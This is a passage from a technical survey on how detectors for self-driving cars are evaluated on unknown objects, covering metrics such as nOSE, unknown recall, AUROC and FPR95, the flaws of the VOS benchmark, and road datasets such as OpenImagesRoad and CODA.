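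nOSE has the same problem if it uses this count. At the third stage it would be 152%, which cannot be the share of unknown objects that the detector absorbed. In the invented test, suppose the 50 absorbed objects carry 70 known-class boxes. A-OSE is then 70 and nOSE is 35%, and adding the 15% flagged and 60% ignored gives 110%.

An evaluator can avoid this by counting each absorbed object once. The evaluator also needs a rule for objects that get both an "unknown" box and a known-class box. Hosoya and colleagues often saw such pairs and suggest an extra round of duplicate removal. If the detector outputs both boxes, counting the object as absorbed is more cautious, because the vehicle's software still receives a nonexistent pedestrian or car.

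### Unknown recall, unknown precision and missing labels

Unknown recall is the share of labelled unknown objects that the detector flags:

$$\text{Unknown recall} = \frac{\text{flagged unknown objects}}{\text{labelled unknown objects}} = \frac{30}{200} = 15\%$$

This is the only metric so far that gives the second detector a bad score. But it does not show whether the detector absorbed or ignored the other 170 objects, and it does not penalize false alarms.

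Unknown precision accounts for false alarms:

$$\text{Unknown precision} = \frac{\text{correct "unknown" boxes}}{\text{all "unknown" boxes}} = \frac{30}{120} = 25\%$$

*Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* (2022) reports both, along with their F1 score, which is 0.19 here. The survey by Li and colleagues lists a third metric with a confusingly similar name, unknown detection precision, which is the share of *localised* unknown objects that get the right label. In the example, the detector boxed 80 unknown objects and labelled 30 of them "unknown", which gives 37.5%. A detector that flagged one unknown object and ignored the other 199 would get 100%.

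Unlabelled objects, such as the traffic cones in COCO-Mixed, make measured unknown precision too low because correct detections of them count as false. Suppose 40 of the 90 "unknown" boxes counted as false are on such cones. The detector's true precision is then 70/120, or 58%, but its measured precision is only 25%. If an improved version also flags another 40 unlabelled cones, its true precision rises to 69% while its measured precision drops to 19%.

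For this reason, *Open-Set Object Detection Using Classification-free Object Proposal and Instance-level Contrastive Learning* (2022) reports unknown recall rather than average precision for unknown objects on VOC and COCO. The paper adds a second test on GraspNet-1Billion, a robot-grasping dataset in which every object has a label.

Missing labels also distort A-OSE and WI. If 30 of the 200 false boxes in the known part of the example are on unlabelled unknown objects, the detector has absorbed 80 objects, and the true WI is 80/970, or 0.082, instead of 0.05. Unknown recall is less sensitive, because unlabelled objects are missing from both the numerator and the denominator. But it describes only the kinds of object that annotators chose to label, which may be easier to find than the rest.

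### Three kinds of average precision

To get unknown average precision (unknown AP), the evaluator treats all unknown classes as one class called "unknown" and calculates its average precision as usual. If the 30 correct boxes in the example all scored higher than the 90 others, unknown AP would be 0.15. If they were spread evenly through the ranking, it would be about 0.04. Evaluators normally also include boxes that score below the detector's working threshold, which can extend the precision-recall curve beyond a recall of 15%.

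Hosoya and colleagues recommend unknown AP for OSOD-III tests because it reflects both missed objects and false alarms and does not depend on a single threshold.

Even in such tests, unknown AP does not distinguish the two kinds of failure. Ammar and colleagues point out that a detector has an unknown AP of zero if it boxes every unknown object but gives them all known labels, and also if it ignores them all. They therefore add two metrics.

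Class-agnostic AP, written $AP_{all}$, treats every predicted box and every labelled object as members of a single class. In the example, 80 of the 200 unknown objects count as found, because the labels on the boxes don't matter. The metric measures how well a detector localises objects, but a detector can score well while absorbing every unknown object. In a mixed test, the result also depends mostly on known objects, which outnumber unknown ones by five to one in the example.

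Class-agnostic AP also penalises double boxes. On road photographs that contain only unknown objects, OpenDet had an unknown AP of 45.4% but a class-agnostic AP of only 32.5%, even though finding an object should be easier than finding it and labelling it correctly. Ammar and colleagues attribute this to OpenDet often drawing both an "unknown" box and a known-class box on the same object. Unknown AP does not include the known-class box, but class-agnostic AP counts it as a duplicate.

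Super-class AP, or $AP_{sc}$, counts a box as correct if its IoU with an unknown object is above 0.5 and its label is either "unknown" or a known class from that object's family. If 35 of the 50 absorbed objects in the example had labels from the right family, such as "motor" for an electric scooter, the detector would get credit for 65 unknown objects instead of 30. Ammar and colleagues compute this metric only on images in which every labelled object is unknown.

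Super-class AP is useful if the car would treat the unknown object and the known class the same way. But a detector with no "unknown" label can still score well on it, so the metric does not measure whether a detector recognises that an object is unfamiliar.

### AUROC and FPR95

Papers on box-level rejection usually report AUROC and FPR95, two metrics from image classification. The rejection method gives every box a score $s$ that should be high for known objects and low for everything else. The evaluator compares the scores of boxes from a test set of known objects with those of boxes from images that should contain no known objects.

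AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen box from the first group has a higher score than one from the second:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{known}} > s_{\text{other}})$$

A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, is the share of boxes in the second group that are accepted when the cut-off is set to accept 95% of the boxes in the first group.

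Suppose the first detector works by box-level rejection. It gives known labels to 80 unknown objects, then rejects 30 of these boxes and accepts 50. If these 80 boxes are the only ones in the second group and the cut-off accepts 95% of the first group, FPR95 is 50/80, or 62.5%. The calculation leaves out the 120 ignored objects because they have no boxes. If the evaluator added another 1,000 unknown objects and the detector ignored them all, the ignored share would rise from 60% to 93%, but FPR95 would still be 62.5%.

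The boxes in the second group need not be on unknown objects either. In an example photograph from Montoya and colleagues, the detector misses the camels and draws a false "car" box. Rejecting that box improves AUROC and FPR95, even though the camels remain undetected. Likewise, every box in the known test set counts as correct, whether or not it matches a labelled object.

The two metrics do not use labels for unknown objects, so missing labels cannot cause a correctly rejected box to be counted as an error. Montoya and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both metrics alongside unknown recall, unknown precision, unknown AP and nOSE. AUROC and FPR95 are suitable for the narrower question of how well a method assesses existing boxes, provided the second group of images contains no known objects.

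### The smallest set that shows all three outcomes

Every labelled unknown object is flagged, absorbed or ignored, so any two shares determine the third. An evaluator can therefore report just unknown recall and nOSE, provided both use the same confidence threshold and count each object once. In the example, these are 15% and 25%, so 60% of the objects are ignored. Readers usually cannot calculate the ignored share from the A-OSE and unknown recall in published tables, because A-OSE may count several boxes per object and use a much lower threshold.

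The evaluator should also state the number of labelled unknown objects. With 200 independent objects, a measured unknown recall of 15% has a 95% margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The margin is wider if the 200 include the same mattress in consecutive video frames, because those labels are not independent.

A detector can improve these shares by labelling too many things "unknown", and two more numbers help reveal this. Recall on known classes, measured at the same threshold, falls when the detector labels cars "unknown". The average number of "unknown" boxes per image shows how often a self-driving car would have to respond to an alarm, and it doesn't depend on whether annotators labelled every traffic cone.

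## Testing a driving detector on photographs from other datasets

Counting flagged, absorbed and ignored objects requires images with a box drawn around every unknown object. Most research on box-level rejection instead uses a test now called the VOS benchmark, which doesn't need such boxes. Du and colleagues introduced it with their rejection method, VOS. Researchers train a detector on BDD100K and run it on ordinary photographs, for example of camels, that supposedly contain none of the ten BDD100K classes. Every box the detector draws there counts as an error, and a good rejection method should reject it.

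### The test step by step

1. Researchers train a Faster R-CNN on 69,853 BDD100K images and choose a confidence threshold. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, ran the detector that Du and colleagues released. They give its threshold as 0.4006, the value with the highest F1 score on validation images.
2. They run the detector on 10,000 BDD100K validation images. Every box above the threshold counts as a correct box on a known object. Lee and colleagues got 206,339 boxes, or about 21 per image.
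3. They run the same detector on 1,880 photographs from COCO and 1,761 from OpenImages. Every box above the threshold counts as an error. Lee and colleagues got 2,382 boxes from COCO and 1,312 from OpenImages.
4. The rejection method gives each box a score, and the researchers calculate AUROC and FPR95 separately for the two sets of photographs.

The simplest rejection score is the box's highest class probability. On COCO, Du and colleagues report an FPR95 of 81% for this score and 44% for their own method. Even a method with an FPR95 of 0% would reject about one known box per BDD100K image, because the cut-off rejects 5% of known boxes and each image has about 21.

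A second version of the test uses a detector trained on the 20 VOC classes and tests it on 930 photographs from COCO and 1,761 from OpenImages. VOC consists of general photographs, so only the BDD100K version uses road images, and only for the known classes.

The test takes little work because nobody has to film unusual objects on roads or draw boxes around them. COCO and OpenImages already have labels that help exclude photographs with known classes, and a person can check the remaining few thousand by eye. Researchers can also compare a new method with older ones on the same released detector. Wilson, Fischer and colleagues (2022) adopted the datasets and both metrics unchanged in *SAFE*, and Lee and colleagues still used them four years later.

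The test depends on four assumptions, and later audits found problems with all of them. The photographs must contain no known objects, and boxes on BDD100K images must cover no unknown ones. The detector must draw boxes on the unknown objects, because objects without boxes don't affect the scores. The rejection method must separate the two groups of boxes by the objects inside them, rather than by general differences between the datasets, such as those between a photograph of a camel and a view through a windscreen.

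### Known objects in the "unknown" photographs

Du and colleagues checked their photographs by hand, but Montoya and colleagues rechecked them for *FindMeIfYouCan* and still found known objects. People or parts of people appeared in 106 images, dining tables in 142 and other known classes in four. Annotators had often labelled the food and cutlery but not the table underneath. The tables matter only for VOC, which has a "dining table" class. For BDD100K, Montoya and colleagues removed images with people, because "pedestrian" is a known class. That left 1,873 photographs from COCO, 7 fewer than before, and 1,695 from OpenImages, 66 fewer.

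He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*, searched the OpenImages photographs with a second detector that recognises more than 500 categories. It found 220 known objects in 104 of the 1,852 images. Fewer than 6% of the images contained known objects, but these objects made up 13.8% of the BDD100K detector's detections there. The share of detections is probably higher than the share of images because a driving detector readily boxes a car and often detects nothing in a photograph without one. These numbers are estimates, since the second detector also makes mistakes. The paper also gives the same count of 220 for VOC, although VOC has a different class list.

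If a photograph contains a car, a correct "car" box counts as a detector error, and it counts as a second error if the rejection method rightly accepts it. This flaw alone makes published results look worse than they should, and it penalises good detectors most. With 220 known objects in the photographs, a detector that finds 90% of them would get 198 undeserved errors. He et al. calculated FPR95 with and without the images containing known objects, and found that these images had raised it by 5.6 percentage points for BDD100K and 9.9 points for VOC.

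The reverse mistake also occurs. The same kind of automatic search found 8,129 unknown objects across 16.5% of the BDD100K validation images. If the detector labels one of these objects as a known class and the rejection method rejects the box, the evaluator records a wrongly rejected known object.

Unknown objects in the validation images shift the cut-off. Suppose these images yield 1,000 boxes, of which 40 lie on unknown objects, and the rejection method correctly gives these 40 the lowest scores. To accept 95% of the boxes, the evaluator may reject only 50, and 40 of those are the boxes on unknown objects. The cut-off therefore accepts 950 of the 960 boxes on known objects, or about 99%. This more lenient cut-off also accepts more boxes from the photographs, so FPR95 rises even though the method scored the 40 boxes correctly. He and colleagues show that unusual known objects have a similar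 effect. In VOC, birds with rare shapes or colours often got very poor scores, sometimes worse than those of most unknown objects, and the evaluator had to loosen the cut-off to keep them.

This kind of contamination can be fixed by removing the affected photographs and labeling the unknown objects in the validation images, though the labeling makes an otherwise cheap test more expensive.

### Photographs without any box

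A larger problem is that the detector often draws no box. The BDD100K Faster R-CNN that Montoya and colleagues tested drew none in 59% of the OpenImages photographs and 45% of the COCO photographs. The AUROC and FPR95 for OpenImages therefore describe only about 720 of the 1,761 photographs.

Du and colleagues write that drawing boxes on unknown objects was not their focus. They wanted any box the detector reports to cover a known object. Compared with an ordinary Faster R-CNN, they found that a detector retrained with VOS produced 25% more boxes on unknown objects and 63% more rejections. They give only relative figures because the number of ignored objects depends heavily on the confidence threshold and on duplicate removal. Montoya and colleagues found that the retrained detector still drew no boxes in 54% of the OpenImages photographs and 40% of the COCO ones.

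Counting photographs also understates how many objects the detector misses, because a single false box in the background makes a photograph count as having a detection. To count objects instead, Montoya and colleagues used existing COCO and OpenImages box annotations that the VOS benchmark leaves unused. They matched the detector's boxes to these at an IoU of 0.5 and calculated unknown recall, unknown precision, unknown AP and nOSE.

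A rejection score can have a high AUROC and still flag few of the labelled unknown objects. One such score, LaRD, measures how far a box's features inside the network lie from those of training objects. With the BDD100K Faster R-CNN on OpenImages, it had an AUROC of 97.7% and an FPR95 of 8.6%, the best values for that detector, but it flagged only 3.4% of the labelled unknown objects.

### Near, far and farther

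Montoya and colleagues also rebuilt the sets of photographs to test whether it matters how closely unknown objects resemble known ones. For the VOC detector, they sorted photographs into *near* unknown objects, which resemble a known class, and *far* ones, which don't. Zebras, foxes, leopards and laptops are near because VOC has horses, dogs, cats and televisions. They added more photographs from both sources and checked each one by hand.

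For BDD100K, instead of splitting the photographs, they compared datasets with CLIP, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar numbers. BDD100K was less similar to its unknown photographs than VOC was to either of its two groups, so they call BDD100K's unknown photographs *farther*. CLIP's numbers reflect an image's style as well as its contents, so "farther" partly means that these photographs don't look like road images.

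The rejection methods flagged about 14% of near unknown objects, averaged over methods and detectors. For farther unknown objects, methods whose scores use the detector's outputs, alone or combined with its features, flagged about 3% on average, and methods whose scores use only the network's internal features flagged about 9%.

One detector, RT-DETR, raises the 9% figure. This relative of DETR had been pre-trained on COCO before its training on BDD100K, so it had already learned many of the supposedly unknown classes. It flagged up to 25% of the unknown objects in the COCO photographs and up to 15% of those in the OpenImages photographs. With the two versions of Faster R-CNN, one ordinary and one retrained with VOS, the scores that use features from the classification stage flagged between 1% and 5.5%.

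The next table covers only the ordinary Faster R-CNN detector and the GEN rejection score, which is based on how evenly the class probabilities are spread. The ignored share is 100% minus the other two shares. It may be off by a few points because the published counts seem to include some objects twice.

| Training data | Unknown objects | Flagged | Absorbed | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Near, from COCO | 26.1% | 14.3% | about 60% |
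| VOC | Far, from COCO | 11.0% | 8.7% | about 80% |
| VOC | Near, from OpenImages | 16.9% | 15.9% | about 67% |
| VOC | Far, from OpenImages | 6.9% | 5.4% | about 88% |
| BDD100K | Farther, from COCO | 3.0% | 2.0% | about 95% |
| BDD100K | Farther, from OpenImages | 3.3% | 0.7% | about 96% |

In image classification, unknown classes that resemble known ones are usually harder to recognize as unknown. Here the detector flags unknown objects more often when they resemble known classes, but it also mislabels them as known classes more often. Montoya and colleagues suggest that the flagging result is reversed because a detector has to locate objects, and one trained to find horses will probably also draw a box around a zebra.

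The table supports this explanation. The VOC detector boxed about 40% of the near objects from COCO and 20% of the far ones, counting flagged and absorbed objects together. Once an object had a box, resemblance made no consistent difference to whether it kept a known label. On COCO, GEN left a known label on 35% of the boxed near objects and 44% of the boxed far ones. On OpenImages, the figures were 48% and 44%. Near objects are absorbed more often mainly because more of them get a box.

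By the same calculation, the BDD100K detector draws a box around only 4–5% of labelled unknown objects, so no rejection score can flag more than that. Montoya and colleagues point out that a lower confidence threshold would supply more boxes to score, and a driving system with a second check after the detector could perhaps tolerate one.

The comparison between near and far objects is fairly sound because the same detector produced both results and the pattern holds in both photo collections. The step to farther objects is much less clear because it also changes the training images, the class list and the style of the test photographs. An electric scooter on a street resembles a motorcycle and stands in a familiar scene, so the 4–5% is weak evidence of how often a BDD100K detector would box one.

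### Recognising the dataset instead of the object

The difference in style also makes good results hard to interpret. A hypothetical rejection score could give 1 to every box in an image taken from a driver's position and 0 to every box in any other image. On the BDD100K version of the test, it would have an AUROC of 100% and an FPR95 of 0%. In a car, it would accept every box, including the one that labels a deer "pedestrian", because the car records every image from the driver's position.

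A method based on a neural network can unintentionally end up close to such a score, because the features inside a box also carry information about the surrounding scene and the camera. To test for this, Lee and colleagues placed a background box of the same size as each detection at a random position in the same image, away from all detections. They calculated how well each rejection score separated the background boxes in BDD100K images from those in the photographs. A score that depends only on detected objects should have an AUROC of 50% on this test.

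The highest class probability came within 7 points of 50, while VOS was about 13 points from 50 and Wilson and colleagues' method, SAFE, was 43. SAFE feeds features from the detector to a small extra network trained to tell boxes in clean images from boxes in slightly altered copies. It had looked like a large advance on this benchmark, cutting the FPR95 for VOC and OpenImages from 48.3% to 17.7%. Lee and colleagues' own method, PLUM, was 4–6 points from 50 on BDD100K, but 23.5 points from 50 with VOC and OpenImages.

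The background check has a weakness. A random box in a photograph of a kitchen usually covers cupboards or crockery, which are unfamiliar to a driving detector, so rejecting it may be correct. A second check avoids this problem by taking the known and unknown objects from the same dataset. Lee and colleagues replaced the boxes on known objects in VOC images with boxes on the same classes in COCO images, and kept the unknown objects from COCO. SAFE's AUROC fell from 78.6% in the ordinary test to 50.2%, about the level of guessing. Much of its success seems to have come from distinguishing VOC images from COCO images.

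The evidence on VOS is mixed. Lee and colleagues report that Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi (2025) found that VOS lost most of its advantage when known and unknown objects both came from COCO. But in Lee and colleagues' own check, the AUROC of VOS changed by only 0.1 points. They replaced only the known boxes in the test and kept a detector trained on VOC, so the two experiments may not be comparable. They ran this check only for VOC, and the difference in style is larger for BDD100K.

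Even the position of a box can give away its source. When Lee and colleagues ran Deformable DETR, a variant of DETR, 2.7% of its boxes on BDD100K images touched the edge of the image. On the COCO photographs, 31.7% did. A "score" that rejects boxes at the edge and accepts all others, with ties counting half, therefore has an AUROC of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.317 - 0.027}{2} = 0.645$$

without using anything inside the box. The likely reason is that photographers fill the frame with their subject, while most objects in a road scene are small and distant. Of the boxes that Faster R-CNN drew on BDD100K, 89% covered less area than a square of 112 by 112 pixels at the detector's input size. This particular shortcut explains only a little of the high results, however. PLUM compares each box only with known boxes of similar size and the same contact with the edge. This lowered its average AUROC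 for Deformable DETR on BDD100K from 95.8% to 94.4%.

Montoya and colleagues' results fit the same suspicion. With Faster R-CNN, LaRD's AUROC was 69% to 74% on the VOC photographs and about 97% on the BDD100K ones. A score that measures distance from the training data should do well on photographs that look nothing like that data. But the objects in those photographs also differ more from the known classes, and these experiments don't separate the two explanations.

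A method that recognises unfamiliar scenes could still warn that a car has left the kind of place its detector was trained for, but it won't help detect a mattress on an otherwise ordinary road.

### What rejection scores offer when labels are missing

Montoya and colleagues still recommend AUROC and FPR95 alongside the metrics that count objects, because the photographs contain many unlabelled unknown objects. Rejecting a "car" box on an unlabelled camel improves AUROC but lowers unknown precision.

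Of the boxes that LaRD rejected from a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K, only 21% in COCO photographs and 16.5% in OpenImages photographs covered a labelled unknown object. Some of the rest probably covered unlabelled objects, and some covered nothing in particular. Rejecting a box that covers nothing is also useful in a car. He et al. give the example of automatic emergency braking for a pedestrian who isn't there.

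Montoya and colleagues also compared the metrics across all their detectors, methods and photographs. AUROC and FPR95 correlated with most of the object-counting metrics, with coefficients between 0.56 and 0.70 in absolute value, so a method with a good AUROC tends to flag more unknown objects. They found no correlation with unknown precision. A moderate correlation over such a varied collection still allows extreme exceptions such as LaRD, which had an AUROC near 98% but a recall of 3.4%.

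The defence is convincing for judging boxes the detector has already drawn, but it doesn't address the objection about shortcuts. A method that rejects every object in a photograph because the image doesn't look like a road scene also gets full credit for rejecting the unlabelled camel. To rule that out, a test needs known and unknown objects in the same kind of image, which for a driving detector means road scenes.

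## Testing on unusual objects in real road scenes

Researchers have three ways to get road images that contain both known and unknown objects. They can take an ordinary driving dataset and hide some of its labelled classes during training, so that buses or traffic cones stand in for unknown objects. They can filter a large photo collection for pictures that show a road. Or they can search recordings from test cars for objects that really are unusual.

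Hiding some classes from a detector during training is easy, but the "unknown" objects are then ordinary traffic. Photo collections offer far more variety, but few of their pictures are taken from a driver's viewpoint. Driving logs show unusual objects in real road scenes, but these objects are so rare that researchers need an automatic search to find them, and the design of that search affects which objects end up in the test.

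### Hiding classes that already have labels

*SalienDet* hides classes in three driving datasets. Its detector learns two classes and then draws 100 boxes on each test image, which the evaluator compares with the hidden classes only. One of the scores is average recall (AR), the mean of the recall at ten IoU thresholds:

$$\text{AR} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{t \in \{0.50,\, 0.55,\, \dots,\, 0.95\}} \text{recall}(t)$$

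An object whose best box has an IoU of 0.62 counts as found at the 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 thresholds and as missed at the other seven, so it adds 0.3 to the average number of objects found. A low AR can therefore result from missed objects, loose boxes or both.

The table compares the paper's detector with Object Localization Network (OLN), which scores boxes by how well they fit an object instead of by class. The numbers of hidden objects are sums of the label counts for each dataset.

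| Known classes | Test images | Hidden objects | Most common hidden objects | AR, *SalienDet* | AR, OLN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, truck | 1,497 from KITTI | 2,081 | Pedestrians, 41% | 32.4% | 14.4% |
| Car, pedestrian | 16,000 from nuScenes | 55,959 | Traffic cones and barriers, 66% | 31.0% | 3.8% |
| Pedestrian, bus (learned on nuScenes) | 10,000 from BDD100K | 108,210 | Cars, 95% | 27.9% | 2.3% |

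The BDD100K test measures almost nothing except whether a detector that has learned pedestrians and buses can draw boxes around cars. In the nuScenes test, debris and things that people push or pull make up 2.4% of the hidden objects. The researchers dropped the nuScenes animal class because it has very few objects, so the test doesn't cover animals such as deer. KITTI's "misc" class, which includes trailers, supplies 170 hidden objects, while vans supply 568. Labelling a van "car" would count as absorption in such a test, although a self-driving car could probably treat the two alike.

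The paper's detector also relies on labels for the supposedly unknown classes. The researchers set aside 500 training images with every class labelled, including the hidden ones, and trained a small network on them to mark where objects probably are. At test time, the detector gets an extra map that highlights visually prominent detail in those areas. Without this map, its AR on nuScenes falls from 31.0% to 4.9%, close to OLN's 3.8%, so nearly all of its lead depends on this step. The researchers acknowledge that such prior knowledge may not be available in practice.

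These AR figures also cover boxes without class labels, so they don't show whether the detector would flag or absorb the objects. In a second experiment, the researchers used the detector's boxes to add "unknown" labels to the training images, then trained an ordinary detector on them. With pedestrians and buses as the known classes, this detector's A-OSE on BDD100K was 2,001, against 7,885 for a Faster R-CNN fine-tuned on the same 500 images. But the paper doesn't report unknown recall, so the difference could come from flagging more objects or from ignoring more.

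The Faster R-CNN's A-OSE rose to 22,661 after trucks and bikes were added to the known classes, even though the second test had fewer images and left only cars and motorcycles unknown. One likely reason is that the detector could now also mislabel cars as trucks. Results from hidden-class tests can depend heavily on which classes the researchers hide.

Olsson and Johansson (2024), in *Exploring Open World Object Detection on Autonomous Driving Image Data*, tested PROB without labelled examples of the hidden classes. PROB is an open-world detector that separately estimates whether a box holds an object and what the object's class is. The images came from the Zenseact Open Dataset, which has 100,000 high-resolution frames from 14 European countries. To save computing time, they kept only clear or partly clear daytime frames, cropped each to 800 by 600 pixels, and discarded crops without moving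 road users, which left about 8,200 images.

Olsson and Johansson introduced the classes in four stages. The detector first learned cars, pedestrians, bicycles and vans, while ten other classes counted as unknown, including trucks, trams, pushchairs, wheelchairs and animals. The second stage added trucks and trailers to the known classes, and the third added motorcycles, trams, pushchairs and heavy equipment. Each stage's training images excluded objects from later classes, so the detector had not seen the unknown objects even without labels.

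| Stage | Unknown recall on Zenseact | Unknown recall on COCO (general photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 17.4% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 19.6% |

Part of the gap comes from small, distant objects. On validation images, PROB found 1 of 104 objects whose boxes covered fewer than 100 pixels, 43% of those between 250 and 500 pixels, and 87% of those above 10,000. Across all sizes, it found 66% of the objects counted, so most of those objects must have belonged to known classes.

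Object size is probably only part of the explanation. In the first stage, mAP on known classes was 31% lower on Zenseact than on COCO, while unknown recall was 79% lower. PROB also had only 3,883 training images and four known classes in that stage, compared with 20 known classes on COCO, so it had less material for learning what objects in general look like. When Olsson and Johansson trained it on large objects first and small ones later, it found more known objects, but unknown recall stayed about the same or fell.

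Even existing labels can be unreliable for testing the detection of unknown objects. In one Zenseact image, an annotator labelled the front of a lorry "truck" and the back "trailer". In another, the same type of vehicle is labelled as a single "truck". With both classes hidden, the first lorry counts as two unknown objects and the second as one.

### Filtering a photo collection for roads

OpenImagesRoad, the test set by Ammar and colleagues, has 228,153 photographs with 1,120,348 labelled objects. From the 1.9 million images in OpenImages, they kept every photograph that shows at least one vehicle or street sign and no indoor object. They took their labels from BigDetection, a cleaned-up version of the OpenImages labels that removes duplicates, such as a building labelled both "skyscraper" and "tower".

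Within each family of classes, Ammar and colleagues treated a class as known if it was in the more common half and had at least 60 labelled objects. They treated the rest as unknown, which gave 50 known and 113 unknown classes. They put photographs with an unknown object only in the validation and test sets.

CEA, the French research organisation that hosts the benchmark, publishes the class list, and some of it suits a driving test well. Cars, trucks and buses are known, while ambulances, golf carts and Segways are unknown. Dogs, cats and horses are known and deer are unknown, which gives a detector some basis for flagging a deer that the BDD100K classes do not provide.

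Other unknown classes have little to do with driving, such as whales, submarines, space shuttles, lighthouses and oysters. Their inclusion suggests that a photograph could count as a road image just because it showed a boat. Trees are also one of the object families, so a detector gets credit for flagging a willow, even though a car that raised an alarm at every willow would be useless.

The table compares OpenDet with OW-DETR++, the pseudo-label method by Ammar and colleagues. The mixed test uses all test photographs, and the unknown-only test uses those in which every labelled object is unknown.

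| Metric | OpenDet, mixed | OpenDet, unknown-only | OW-DETR++, mixed | OW-DETR++, unknown-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown recall | 71.5% | 82.3% | 74.5% | 84.7% |
| Unknown AP | 9.3% | 45.4% | 3.1% | 9.0% |
| Class-agnostic AP | 48.6% | 32.5% | 49.4% | 56.4% |
| Super-class AP | Not defined | 11.7% | Not defined | 37.9% |

OpenDet's unknown AP is almost five times as high in the unknown-only test as in the mixed test, although its unknown recall is only moderately higher. Most of the difference must therefore come from false positives. In the mixed test, every "unknown" box on a car or a pedestrian is a false positive. These errors can't occur in the unknown-only test because its photographs contain no known objects.

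An invented example shows how large this effect can be. A detector flags 80 of 100 unknown objects and draws 40 "unknown" boxes on background, so its unknown precision is 80/120, or 67%. Then the evaluator adds photographs with 900 known objects, and the detector draws an extra "unknown" box on 300 of those objects. It still flags the same 80 unknown objects, but its unknown precision falls to 80/420, or 19%.

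OpenDet often draws both a known-class box and an "unknown" box on an unknown object, and it may well do the same on known objects. For a self-driving car, mixed results on known objects would matter much more, because most objects in traffic are known.

OW-DETR++ has a different weakness, an unknown AP of only 9.0% in the unknown-only test. It places its boxes well, clearly beating OpenDet on class-agnostic AP. Its super-class AP is also much higher than OpenDet's, but that metric also accepts known labels from the right family, so much of the score probably comes from boxes such as "truck" on an ambulance. Its unknown recall can still be 84.7% because recall only requires a correct "unknown" box somewhere in the output, while AP is low if many false "unknown" boxes have higher scores than the correct ones.

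A likely reason is that the training images contain none of the 113 unknown classes. The regions that OW-DETR++ pseudo-labels as "unknown" must therefore show something else, such as parts of buildings or known objects that annotators missed. The detector can still learn from these regions where objects tend to be, but they are poor examples of how an ambulance differs from a truck. Ammar and colleagues likewise conclude that pseudo-label methods separate broad families well but similar classes badly.

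Both detectors also detect known objects poorly. Their mAP on the 50 known classes was 18.4% and 19.9% in the mixed test, while both reached at least 80% on VOC's 20 classes in a test on general photographs. Some confusion between known and unknown objects may therefore arise because the 50 classes, many of them rare, are hard to learn.

### Searching driving logs for rare objects

Most datasets of unusual road objects have pixel masks rather than boxes. *SDAC*, by Gong, Zhang and colleagues, lists Fishyscapes, CAOS and SegmentMeIfYouCan as benchmarks with pixel masks, and only CODA as having boxes. Pixel scores are a poor measure of how many objects a method finds. If a scene contains a cow of 19,000 pixels and ten bricks of 100 pixels each, a method that marks only the cow finds 95% of the unusual pixels but one of the eleven objects. Grouping neighbouring pixels into regions helps only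 partly, since two dogs close together form one region and a pole in front of a cow splits it into two. It is also impossible to tell from a mask labelled only "unusual" whether a detector would have ignored the cow or called it a pedestrian. Gong and colleagues' own dataset, made in the CARLA simulator, has both masks and boxes, so methods can be scored by pixel and by object.

Li and colleagues built CODA from three collections of real driving scenes. KITTI and nuScenes already had labels for some uncommon objects, so people could choose scenes directly. The third, ONCE, has a million scenes from Chinese cities, too many to inspect by hand, so Li and colleagues designed an automatic search that uses the car's camera and its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams.

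1. **Cluster the lidar points.** The program removes the points at ground level and sorts the rest into objects. For two neighbouring beams, it compares the angle $\theta$ with a fixed limit, apparently 8°. If the beams hit something at distances $d_1$ and $d_2$, with $d_1$ the longer, and the angle between them is $\alpha$, then

$$\theta = \arctan\frac{d_2 \sin\alpha}{d_1 - d_2\cos\alpha}$$

Suppose the beams are 0.2° apart. If they hit points 20 and 20.05 metres away, $\theta$ is 54° and the program assigns both points to one object. If the second point is 25 metres away, $\theta$ is 0.8° and the program assigns the points to different objects. It then draws a box around each cluster in the camera image, leaving out clusters that are very small or far away.

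2. **Remove the background.** A network trained on Cityscapes assigns a class to every pixel of the image. The program deletes boxes that largely cover road, pavement, buildings, walls, fences, poles, plants, terrain or sky.

3. **Remove objects a detector already finds.** A strong detector, trained on millions of similar scenes, looks for common classes such as cars and pedestrians. The program deletes every remaining box that overlaps one of its detections by more than a set amount. A car that the detector misses stays in, which is how CODA gets its hard examples of known classes.

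4. **Let people check the rest.** About 10% of the ONCE scenes still had a candidate box. People went through them and kept 1,057 scenes, roughly one in a thousand of the original million. The CLIP network suggested class names, an annotator corrected names and boxes and added missed objects, and two more annotators verified the result.

Annotators also labeled many objects that the program had missed. In the scenes they kept, the program had proposed 1,522 boxes, but the finished labels cover 4,413 objects. Against those labels, the program's boxes had an AR of only 5.1%, so the search is better at finding promising scenes than at finding every object in them.

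The complete CODA dataset has 1,500 scenes with 5,937 labelled objects in 34 classes. KITTI is the source of 309 scenes and nuScenes of 134. About 9% of the scenes are at night and 4% show rain. Most of the objects are traffic cones, barriers and similar equipment, so an overall score on CODA depends mainly on these and much less on dogs and runaway tyres.

The rarity of these scenes also means that even infrequent false alarms can outnumber correct detections. Suppose one scene in a thousand contains four unusual objects, the rest contain none, and a detector flags all four. If it also draws one false "unknown" box in every 50 ordinary scenes, it produces about 20 false alarms for every four correct detections, a precision of 17%. Testing on CODA can't reveal this problem because every scene in it contains an unusual object.

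### CODA's results in 2022

Li and colleagues tested detectors trained on three driving datasets. The best, a RetinaNet trained on BDD100K, had an AR of 12.8% on all CODA objects. ORE, the open-world detector by Joseph and colleagues, was trained on SODA10M, a Chinese driving dataset. Its AR was 8.3% on all CODA objects and 3.4% on classes outside CODA's six common ones.

The 12.8% counts boxes with any label, including those on absorbed objects, while the 3.4% counts only boxes that ORE labelled "unknown". RetinaNet's AR on the same uncommon classes was 9.7%, higher than ORE's 3.4%, but RetinaNet has no "unknown" label. Li and colleagues instead counted its boxes for BDD100K classes outside the common six, such as "traffic sign", and matched them to any uncommon object. A cone labelled "traffic sign" therefore counts as found, and so does an actual traffic sign, which a BDD100K detector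 has learned to detect.

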